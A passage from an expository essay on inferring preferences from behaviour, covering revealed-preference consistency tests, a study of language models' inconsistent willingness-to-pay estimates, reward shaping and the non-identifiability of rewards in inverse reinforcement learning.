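In the snack example, each purchase cost £10 and the alternative cost £8. If the tester counts only 90 per cent of each budget, or £9, the person could still have bought the alternative with money to spare, so the contradiction remains. At 80 per cent, the alternative uses up the whole £8, so neither preference is strict any more and the index is 0.8. One minus the index measures waste. If the person really likes the week 2 bundle at least as much, they paid £10 in week 1 for something no better than they could have had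 for £8. The index does not show which purchase was the mistake.

Because the same cut applies to every budget, one serious mistake can determine the score for a whole year of otherwise careful shopping. The Houtman–Maks index counts how many purchases can stay in the record without a contradiction, which in the snack example is one of the two. Another measure is based on how much a trader could make from the contradiction by giving the person whichever bundle they claim to prefer and keeping the difference in cost. In the example, the trader would make £2 each week, or £4 in total out of the £20 spent.

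Researchers have not agreed on the score at which behaviour counts as nearly consistent. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) report in *Are consumers rational?* that Varian suggested 0.95 while admitting that his reasons were mainly sentimental, and that other researchers have used 0.90 or 0.99. How hard it is to reach 0.95 may also depend on which budgets the person faced.

### When passing is easy

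Suppose a shopper spends their whole budget each month, and the budget grows every month while prices stay the same, so the budget lines on a graph never cross. The shopper can always afford what they bought in earlier months, but could not have afforded any later month's purchases earlier. No chain of revealed preferences can then lead back to where it started, so the shopper will pass the test however erratically they choose.

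The power of a test is its chance of catching behaviour that does not come from maximising utility. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it by having imaginary consumers spend their whole budgets at random and counting how many fail. The snack example has little power by this measure. The two budget lines cross, but the person's choices contradict each other only if each week's choice would also have cost no more than £10 at the other week's prices. A third of each line meets this condition, so a consumer who picks a random point on each line fails one time in nine and passes the other eight.

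Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called predictive success, which is the share of real consumers who pass minus the share of random ones who do. If 95 per cent of real shoppers passed the snack test, predictive success would be only about 0.06. A high pass rate would be much more informative if the test covered more purchases at more varied prices.

The power Bronars's benchmark gives can depend on the kind of random behavior it assumes, and people who ignore prices do not necessarily spread their spending evenly over all the goods. Cherchye and colleagues avoid choosing a kind of randomness by using the person's own record. They keep the prices and total spending on each occasion, but shuffle the proportions in which the person bought the goods between occasions. Someone who ignored prices and budgets would have been just as likely to produce any of the shuffled records as the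 real one. The test counts how many shuffled records have an efficiency index at least as high as the real one's.

The researchers illustrate this with nine made-up purchases of two goods that score 0.984. The nine sets of proportions can be matched with the nine budgets in 362,880 ways, and 2.49 per cent of these score as well or better. The researchers can therefore reject random choice at the usual 5 per cent level, but not at 1 per cent. They assume the person is choosing at random unless the purchases provide evidence against it, which reverses the ordinary burden of proof.

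A short record of purchases can seldom rule out random choice. In simulations of nearly perfect maximisers who bought two goods, the test rejected random choice at the 5 per cent level only 2 per cent of the time after six purchases, but every time after twenty. Some consistent shoppers will never pass. For example, a person who always wants two parts cereal to one part milk buys them in the same proportions at any price, so shuffling the purchases changes nothing.

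Cherchye and colleagues also imagine a household in which Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of doing the week's shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob does the reverse. Both know exactly what they want, but together they count as a random consumer. A shop that fits one utility function to the purchases on their shared loyalty card will be trying to estimate preferences that neither of them has.

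### What experimental subjects and shoppers do

Cherchye and colleagues applied their test to an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, in which people divided tokens between themselves and somebody else. The experimenters varied how much a token was worth to each side, which changed the price of giving. The test rejected random choice at the 1 per cent level for 72 per cent of the 76 people who made 50 such choices each, and for 83 per cent of another 65 people, who had a second possible recipient. Most people's choices about giving were therefore recognisably consistent.

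Their results for real shoppers are harder to interpret. They come from records of the food that 494 American consumers bought between June 1991 and June 1993, grouped into four-week periods. Of these shoppers, 416, or 84.2 per cent, broke GARP at least once. Most of the violations were small. The average efficiency index was 0.95 and the median was 0.97, though one shopper scored as low as 0.43.

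The average score of 0.95 meets Varian's suggested cut-off, but the test rejected random choice for only 10 per cent of the shoppers at the 1 per cent level, and for 40 per cent at the 10 per cent level. These figures are higher than chance alone would produce, so some shoppers were responding to prices consistently. For most shoppers, though, shuffling their purchases often gave scores just as high.

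That does not mean most people buy food at random, because grocery prices may not have varied enough to expose random choice, and many of the records probably mix the tastes of several people. Cherchye and colleagues think the theory is often too permissive, and they also tested a stricter version in which utility is "quasi-linear", meaning that it equals the value of the goods plus the money left over. The median index fell to 0.84, but the share of shoppers for whom they could reject random choice at the 1 per cent level rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Random records fit the stricter theory much less well, so even a looser fit to it is better evidence that a shopper is maximising utility.

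### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Purchase records show how people behave when they decide in one particular way. Psychologists have found some of the clearest contradictions by asking the same person to decide in two ways. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets like these:

- The safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 chance of losing $1.
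- The riskier bet has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 chances of losing $1.50.

Two bets, one safer and one riskier, are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked the least they would sell each for. Suppose a woman asks for $5 for the riskier bet and $3.90 for the safer one. She values the riskier bet the same as $5 and the safer bet the same as $3.90, and she prefers $5 to $3.90, so she should choose the riskier bet. If she chooses the safer one, this is a preference reversal, and no single utility function fits both her prices and her choice.

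Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. The $16 prize would then affect the woman's price more than her choice. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from how psychologists ran their experiments, for example because the subjects had too little reason to think carefully. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to rule out such explanations, some with real money at stake, and people still reversed their preferences.

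A model fitted to the woman's prices would recommend the riskier bet, while one fitted to her choices would recommend the safer one. Each might predict new answers of the kind it was fitted to very well, so someone who tested only one model, and only on that kind of answer, would not find the conflict.

### Language models that price for a person

In some recent AI systems, the user describes what they want in ordinary words, and a language model, rather than the user, estimates how much they would pay for each option. The system then fits a utility function to the estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility function can fit such estimates. They wrote nine descriptions of a user's preferences, three each for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

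They asked two kinds of question about each user. In one, they asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. In the other, they gave two items with their listed prices and asked how much the price of the second item would have to change before the user was indifferent between them.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $460 for an evening one, and the tickets cost $350 and $380. The morning flight is then worth $50 more than its price and the evening flight $80 more, so the evening fare could rise by $30 before the two flights were equally attractive. If the model estimates that fare change directly, it should also get a rise of $30. If it instead estimates that the evening fare would have to fall by $10 to make the flights equally attractive, the two estimates differ by $40 and lead to different recommendations.

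Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each. They averaged the repeated answers so that random variation would not look like a contradiction, then searched for the utility function that came closest to the averages. The function could give any item any value. They assumed only that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. They ran nine tests on each model, one per description. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 failed four.

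Most of the inconsistency appeared between answers to the two kinds of question. For 48 pairs of offers, the researchers compared the difference in value implied by the single-item prices with the direct answer. The share of pairs with a statistically clear mismatch ranged from 41.7 to 87.5 per cent. The typical errors below are the gaps that remained after fitting the best possible utility function, as a share of the listed prices.

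| Model | Pairs with a clear mismatch | Pairs with a clear reversal | Typical error, flights | Typical error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 44.9% |

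A mismatch can be clear but too small to matter, and the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in only a few pairs. Typical errors ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for flights and apartments. They were much larger for hotels, though the researchers warn against comparing the three categories because the sets of questions differed.

Qwen had the fewest mismatches, so it looks the most consistent, but it also had the largest errors for both flights and hotels. It probably had few mismatches because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a contradiction harder to establish. The model with the fewest mismatches might therefore be the one whose contradictions the test was least able to detect.

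The models did somewhat better on direct comparisons alone. Ford and colleagues compared two offers by way of an intermediate one, added the two answers, and checked the total against the answer to a direct comparison. The total and the direct answer clearly disagreed in 6.2 to 68.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but reversals were rare. In a smaller test, they divided each of four changes into more and more steps, and every model's average error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

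The assumption about money, which ignores tight budgets, could explain some of the failures. A traveller with only $400 to spend might not treat an extra $50 the same way at every price. But a system that fits this kind of utility function to a model's answers relies on the same assumption, so the failures matter to its users whatever the cause.

Passing the test would show only that a model's answers agree with one another. A language model could ignore the description of the user and value every flight at its usual market price, whether the user was a student or a banker. Its answers would still fit a single utility function perfectly. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from real people, so they cannot tell whether any model's values were close to a user's own, or which of two conflicting answers was closer.

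People contradict themselves too. Ford and colleagues cite research suggesting that people seldom make badly circular choices, once a tester allows for random variation. But the prices people give can conflict with their choices, as preference reversals show. Ford and colleagues therefore propose putting the same questions to the people who wrote the descriptions. If a user's own prices and choices conflict, a faithful digital twin's would conflict in the same places, and a twin that passed every consistency test would get some of the user's answers wrong.

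## Different utility functions that predict the same behaviour

Even if a person's choices pass every consistency test and a model predicts everything they will ever do, the model's utility function may be badly wrong, because very different utility functions can produce identical predictions. Some of these differences are harmless, like the choice of scale in the crisps example, but others would lead an AI to give a person what they most want to avoid.

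### Reward shaping

When Tom leaves his office, he turns left to walk home through a park or right to walk home along a busy street. Suppose he gets a reward of 2 from the park walk, 1 from the street walk, and nothing from the turn itself. He values a reward one step away at 0.9 of the same reward now, so his discount factor g is 0.9. Turning left is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to him, and turning right is worth 0.9. Under the logistic rule with b = 1, he will turn left about 71 per cent of the time.

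Suppose instead that Tom gets 1.8 from turning left, 0.9 from turning right, and nothing from either walk. The difference is still 0.9, so the prediction is still 71 per cent. But Tom likes parks under the first reward function and likes turning left under the second.

Computer scientists call this kind of change reward shaping, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the general recipe in 1999. Take any function F, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward

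r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + g·E[F(s′)] − F(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and E is the average over the situations the action might lead to. In Tom's case, F is 2 in the park, 1 on the street, and 0 at the office and at home. Turning left gains 0.9 × 2, and the park walk loses 2, the value of F in the park.

The change doesn't affect behaviour because a person loses on leaving a situation whatever they gained on entering it, once both amounts are discounted to the same moment. Only the F of the starting point is left over, and that is the same for every plan.

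*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If people look ahead and choose by the logistic rule, and the modeller knows b, g and where each action leads, then two reward functions predict the same behaviour only if they differ by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an exception for situations that never arise. For example, if Tom never goes up to the office roof, the modeller can't learn from a record of his evenings what he would think of the view.

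This ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to forecast Tom's walks from this office or build a robot that copies them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) similarly notes that a learned reward can be useful for imitation without matching the person's real preferences, but has to match them if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

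The two reward functions also agree in some new situations. If the council paid Tom 1 for every right turn, turning right would be worth 1.9 under either one. They can disagree when actions lead to different places than before. Suppose Tom's firm moves across the road, so that the park is now on his right. He will turn right 71 per cent of the time if he likes parks, and left 71 per cent of the time if he likes turning left. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the ambiguity became a practical problem when researchers tried to use a reward function in a different environment from the one where it was learned.

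Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in every situation. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the payoff of replacing an engine came from the price of a new one. Kang proves that the choices then determine all the other payoffs, but these are correct only if the assumed payoffs are. An economist who assumed that Tom gets nothing from either walk would conclude that he likes turning left.

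Machine-learning researchers sometimes assume that rewards depend only on where a person is. This rules out a liking for left turns, since a turn is not a place, so the assumption is false for anyone who does like turning left. Kang finds that a well-known method based on this assumption recovers the true reward only under further conditions, including that the result of every action is certain.

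### One habit, several explanations

The shaping theorem assumes that the modeller knows how Tom turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer would teach the observer nothing.

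Leo buys a £2 lottery ticket every Friday. Below are three possible explanations, each with what an AI might do for him if it accepted that explanation.

| What Leo wants | How he chooses | What an AI serving him might do |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | Rationally, so he does what he most wants | Buy him more tickets |
| To avoid lottery tickets | Anti-rationally, so he does what he least wants | Keep tickets away from him |
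| Savings | With a bias, so he greatly overrates his chance of winning | Put the £2 in a savings account |

All three explanations predict that Leo buys a ticket every Friday. If an experimenter offered him a free ticket, he would probably take it. The rational Leo would take it because he likes tickets, the anti-rational Leo because he hates them, and the biased Leo because he thinks it may make him rich. If the price rises to £50 and Leo doesn't buy one, the anti-rational explanation still fits if he hates keeping £50 more than he hates having a ticket.

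Any reward function can explain any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in one line, using a planner that ignores the reward function and always carries out the policy. With that planner, Leo would be in the shop on Friday whether he wanted tickets, savings or something unrelated to either.

Assuming that everyone is perfectly rational does not help, because the modeller will always find some overcomplicated utility function that fits their behaviour. Armstrong points this out in a discussion of Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. If a gunman forces a woman to say that she is perfectly happy, the modeller has to conclude that she likes being threatened. In the same discussion, Jessica Taylor raised the opposite possibility, that people might not like apples but act as if they do because they are irrational.

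An AI that cannot tell which explanation is true might compromise, but this can at best halve the largest possible loss. Suppose having plenty of tickets is worth 1 to Leo if he loves them and −1 if he hates them, and having none is worth the reverse. An AI that picks either extreme risks a loss of 2 compared with the best it could have done. A halfway policy worth 0 loses 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The same limit applies to any reward function and its negative. Everitt and colleagues had proved a result of this kind in 2017. One of the reviewers whose comments NIPS (2018) published thought this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper added little and that the real contribution was their argument about simplicity.

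### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational Leo as needlessly complicated. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

Their argument starts from the fact that a planner and a reward function together produce Leo's policy. A program that contains both needs only one more short instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", to output everything Leo does. So no explanation of Leo's behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for his policy.

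We can easily build other explanations that are almost as short as that. In one, Leo wants nothing and just carries out the policy. In another, he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy lists and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the largest immediate reward. Each consists of the program for the policy plus a line or two. Yet an AI could serve the first Leo by doing anything, and it would serve the second by making sure he never changed his behaviour, including his mistakes.

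Preferring simpler models also barely helps to tell a reward function from its opposite. Suppose Leo really wants savings and overrates his chances. A model could put a minus sign in front of his reward function, so that he wants to be poor, and have the planner reverse the sign before it does anything else. It would predict the same behaviour, and its program would be only a few symbols longer than the true model's.

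Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express such simple operations briefly. Without some such restriction, a critic could design a language in which a single character stands for the correct explanation.

The last step is the conjecture that a sensible person's explanation of Leo would be much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify which parts of his behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation of one of those shoppers would have to specify how much of a price came from the digits and how much from a liking for chocolate, and why the digits affected prices for chocolate more than for wine. A program that only predicts the price doesn't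 need to separate bias from taste. There may also be more than one sensible explanation, since a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest available. If Leo's brain produces his behaviour by combining a wish for savings with bad estimates of the odds, the shortest program for his policy might do the same. The explanations built from the policy would then be slightly longer than the correct one, and applying Occam's razor would give the right answer. The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the other result also asked for better support for this step, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply.

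Even if the conjecture is false, the correct explanation is only a few symbols shorter than its own negative, and a different programming language could reverse the order, so the difference is a weak basis for decisions about Leo's savings. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations built from the policy above, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which Leo wants nothing on weekdays and is rewarded for following the policy at weekends.

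### Why physicists do not have this problem

Physicists can also invent rival theories that make identical predictions. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations describe. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer who used the angel theory to correct a satellite's clocks would still get the right answer.

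People also use preference models to decide what to do for someone, so swapping two models that make identical predictions is not safe in the same way. One commenter on the post notes that even the angels would matter to a person who cared about their welfare. Hardly anyone cares about the angels' welfare, but Leo does care whether he ends up with tickets or savings.

Another commenter describes someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. An AI that understood this might help the person cut down. But the person would probably also want heroin after trying it, so a different AI might decide that avoiding heroin is a mistake and supply some. Most people would welcome the help with coffee and be horrified by the heroin. Yet each AI treats part of the person's present behaviour as an error, and both can predict that behaviour perfectly.

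A behaviourist could answer that the explanations of Leo don't conflict, because they only summarise the same pattern of choice in different ways. That is reasonable for somebody forecasting ticket sales. But an AI that manages Leo's money has to decide what to do with the £2. If it assumes that Leo wants whatever he chooses, it will buy the ticket even if he only buys tickets because he misunderstands the odds.

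### Odd desires and false beliefs

Misunderstanding the odds means having a false belief about the world, and false beliefs create the same ambiguity even when the person reasons perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money.

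She may call because she wants the money and has worked out that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he has the four tens. The two desires are opposites in this hand, but each comes with a belief that makes calling rational.

If Alice could see Bob's cards, her next move would be much more informative, because the observer would know what she believes about his hand. Calling against a weak hand would suggest that she wants the money. Telling the woman in the allergy example the truth about the fruit helps in the same way. But the inference about Alice works only if the observer also assumes that she is trying to get what she wants. An anti-rational Alice, who acts against her own wants, would make the same call if she wanted Bob to win.

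Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that people's beliefs are correct and inferring their rewards, or by treating the rewards as known and inferring the beliefs. In Rawat and Rust's example, a researcher who assumes that tennis servers want to win can use their choices to infer what they believe about their chances. Neither assumption is safe for Leo. He might know the odds exactly and be happy to pay £2 for a week of daydreaming, or he might think of the ticket as an investment.

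In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and impatience, because treating persistent errors as random noise can lead to the wrong preferences. They also asked people to explain the same behaviour. Where several explanations fitted, the program could reproduce the range that people gave. Showing that range is probably the most useful thing a program can do when the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, because anyone who wants to act on a single answer can see that others also fit.

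False beliefs also matter when forecasting what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs about what causes what. Behaviour doesn't fully reveal these beliefs either, so two sets of beliefs that fit all past choices may lead to different choices once the environment changes.

### Watching people in different environments

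The simplest way to find out whether Tom likes parks or left turns is to watch him after the office move, because his walks from both offices together can rule out one of the two reward functions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs that two environments can be enough to remove the shaping ambiguity, if actions have sufficiently different results in each. The reward function is then determined except for its zero point.

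Watching people is expensive, so Villin and colleagues designed a program that selects the environments in which to watch them. It first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn, then picks the environment where another demonstration would provide the most information about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain.

The tests used sets of 100 small mazes in which a simulated expert earns rewards for reaching three goals. From 20 demonstrations, a version of the method that chose its mazes from the start learned a reward function as useful as the one that a program taking the mazes in turn learned from 100. The version that chose its mazes often picked ones in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered evenly, which showed that it did not prefer any of the ordinary squares to the others.

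In another test, the researchers used ten randomly generated environments, some much more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss from using the learned reward functions in 1,000 new environments. The loss was 0.126 when the program chose which environment to watch each demonstration in, 0.196 when it took the environments in turn, and 0.244 when it saw only one of them. The researchers also prove that some error can remain however many demonstrations the program sees, if a new environment depends on a part of the reward function that none of the old ones revealed.

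People can also fail to demonstrate something they care about. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and forget to keep it away from other people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that identifies which features its teacher neglected, then asks the teacher to compare pairs of movements that differ in those features. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way improved what the robot learned, and so did telling people which feature to attend to. The researchers could check what the robot had learned because they had told the participants what it should be trying to do. They also gave the robot a list of all the features that might matter, which nobody can do with confidence for a person's life as a whole.

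These methods deal with shaping and with situations that the person has not yet faced or attended to. They do not separate the three explanations of Leo, because his policy already covers every environment he could be in. If he moves to a town that sells tickets on Tuesdays and buys one there, the anti-rational explanation fits that purchase too. Villin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their expert chooses well, with a known amount of randomness. They show that if the expert chooses less well than assumed, the error in the learned reward can grow in proportion to the shortfall.

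### Decisions under uncertainty

A doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests leave no doubt, every competent doctor will make the same decision, so an observer learns nothing about how they weigh unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. An observer can learn more from decisions in doubtful cases, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how much.

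Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who wants to minimise the average loss should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats patients whose probability is 20 per cent or higher and sends the others home, c is 0.2, so she counts a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

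The observer needs cases near her threshold to find it. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then by Laidlaw and Russell's formula 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If every case were clear-cut, the observer could not estimate c that precisely from any number of decisions.

The method can also work for doctors who make mistakes. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, they can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and look for her threshold on that scale. Even if the observer doesn't know what she ignores, they can sometimes work it out from her decisions, though this may take many more decisions.

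Uncertain decisions thus show how large one utility gap is compared with another, which the choices between crisps and fruit did not show. But the calculation requires the doctor's probabilities, so an observer who doesn't know them can again confuse her beliefs with her desires. A doctor who treats patients at a true risk of 20 per cent may fear missing heart attacks, or may think the risk is 50 per cent. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. They also assume that she always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one. This second assumption excludes a doctor who wants to harm her patients and fails through anti-rationality, so the method cannot test whether such a doctor exists.

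### Looking inside the person

Two people with identical policies may still make their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine finding the program that Alice runs when she plays poker against Bob. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Both programs would call in this hand, but the first looks like the program of someone who wants to win, and the second like that of someone who wants to lose.

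This is good news for mentalists, and might also help distinguish the explanations of why Leo buys lottery tickets. If he pictures the jackpot and never thinks about the odds, that supports the biased explanation over one in which he buys tickets purely for fun. How long he takes to decide could also be evidence.

But Armstrong and Mindermann add that reading the program helps only if its labels mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no labels, so if a scan showed that activity in part of Leo's brain rises just before he buys a ticket, the activity might reflect how much he wants the ticket or how much he dreads it. A researcher would have to decide which by looking at what else the activity goes with, such as smiling or trying to get away. In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of a brain would not be enough without a rule for reading off its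 beliefs, preferences and biases.

Evolution doesn't supply this rule, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that hates food and always does what it hates will eat just as well as one that likes food, so working against its own desires wouldn't make it die out.

### Assumptions about what people are like

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make some assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that no amount of observation could supply them. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without another premise.

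People evidently make such assumptions all the time. Nobody who sees Leo in the shop wonders whether he hates lottery tickets, and people often agree about who is making a mistake. Since the proofs apply to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Davidson's principle of charity is one attempt to state these assumptions.

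A weak assumption is enough to rule out some explanations of Leo's behaviour. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can exclude the anti-rational Leo, and also the Leo who wants nothing, since he has nothing to get. Few people would object to building that assumption into an AI. Choosing between a Leo who enjoys the daydream and one who wants savings takes a more specific assumption, perhaps that what he would do after learning the odds counts for more than what he does now. An observer who assumes this can tell him the odds and see whether he still buys a ticket on Friday.

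That test could count against a model of Leo, but only for people who accept the assumption behind it. Others might think his long-standing habits are better evidence of what he wants than his reaction to a lecture on probability. His choices cannot settle that disagreement, so a developer who builds either view into an AI should state which one and be ready to defend it.

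## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

In a simulation, researchers can compare an inferred utility function with the true one. They can't do this with a real person such as Leo, because nobody can look up what a lottery ticket is worth to him. Researchers write a program that chooses according to a utility function they specify, record its choices, and give the record to a method that infers preferences. Then they check how close the inferred function is to the one they specified.

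If a researcher gives a program utilities of 2 for crisps, 1 for fruit and 0 for nuts, and the program chooses by the logistic rule with b = 1, it will choose crisps over fruit about 73 per cent of the time. Given enough choices, a method based on the same rule will recover the differences between these utilities. Simulations are more informative when the researcher programs the chooser to violate the method's assumptions, as real people do.

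Comparing the recovered utilities with the planted ones number by number can mislead. If the planted utilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, a method that returns 200, 100 and 0 has the ranking right, although its numbers are far off. A method that returns 0, 0.01 and 0.02 is numerically very close but has the ranking reversed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore remove differences in scale and shaping before they measure the distance between two reward functions. Their distance is 0 if both functions rank all possible policies in the same order, and 1 if the rankings are opposite.

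### A procrastinator and a closed café

In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans gave an early account of what can go wrong. They simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the method has to infer how much she values finishing.

They first fitted a model in which Alice plans perfectly apart from random errors. Waiting leaves her slightly worse off, so a perfect planner would either do the work on the first day or never do it. After Alice had waited six days, the model gave a very high probability that finishing the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on day nine, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the model now treated all nine days as random error.

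The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give immediate unpleasantness much more weight than unpleasantness even a day away. Such a person might rate work as 1 on a scale of unpleasantness if she has to do it today, but only 0.5 if she imagines doing it tomorrow, so every morning until the last one she would rather put it off. This model never assigned a high probability to the possibility that Alice did not care about the task.

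False assumptions about what a person knows can do similar damage. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's cases, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the modeller assumes that people know the opening hours, the person will seem to have wanted the walk itself. The modeller can also be wrong about the options. If the fruit had sold out before lunch but the modeller assumes it was available, every packet of crisps will count as evidence against a preference for fruit. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that mistakes about the options are catastrophic in some cases.

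A model may predict behavior accurately and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal would score lower if it got two days wrong, perhaps because it misjudged when the person would rest.

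They consider the objection that the right model would be better at predicting finer details, such as which chapters a student revises before an exam. They find this reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built without this structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

### Which mistakes do no harm

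A wrong choice model can still produce a correct utility function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out when this happens. Two reward functions are equivalent if they agree on whatever the modeller needs to know, such as the ranking of policies. The wrong choice model is harmless if the person behaves exactly as it would predict for some reward function equivalent to their true one.

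For example, a modeller who assumes the wrong value of b will misjudge the size of the utility gaps, as with the crisps, but will still rank the options correctly.

A modeller who needs to know only the best action in each situation can assume less about how the person chooses. The same condition implies that the logistic rule will identify the best action for anyone who takes it more often than any other, whatever the exact frequencies. Alice does not meet even this weaker requirement, because she put the work off on eight days out of nine.

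Wrong assumptions about patience are more dangerous. Suppose a woman can have a cake today, worth 5 to her, or a concert in two days, worth 10. Her discount factor is 0.6 a day, so the concert is worth 3.6 to her now and she usually takes the cake. A modeller who knows the value of the cake but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the concert is worth about 4.4. An assistant that used this estimate and could provide either one immediately would give her the cake, which she likes half as much as the concert.

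Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that none of the three standard choice models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to a mistake about where actions lead. They found the result about the discount factor somewhat surprising, because researchers often pick the factor rather arbitrarily. The models differ in how sensitive they are to other errors. The assumption that people always act optimally is highly sensitive, while the logistic rule is robust to at least moderate departures. A third model, in which people trade some reward for more random behaviour, falls between them.

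These results classify a learned reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between the two functions and conclude, more pessimistically, that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. For example, if a woman chooses crisps over fruit 51 per cent of the time, the logistic rule gives crisps a very slightly higher reward. A slight habit of reaching to the right could reduce that figure to 49 per cent and reverse the inferred ranking.

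If she barely cares which snack she gets, the reversal hardly matters. But someone with a strong preference who chooses very carelessly might also take crisps 51 per cent of the time, and then the same small habit would matter a lot. More data would not help, because the proofs already assume the modeller knows the person's policy exactly.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

When people train a robot by comparing short clips of its behaviour, the usual choice model assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each one equally often.

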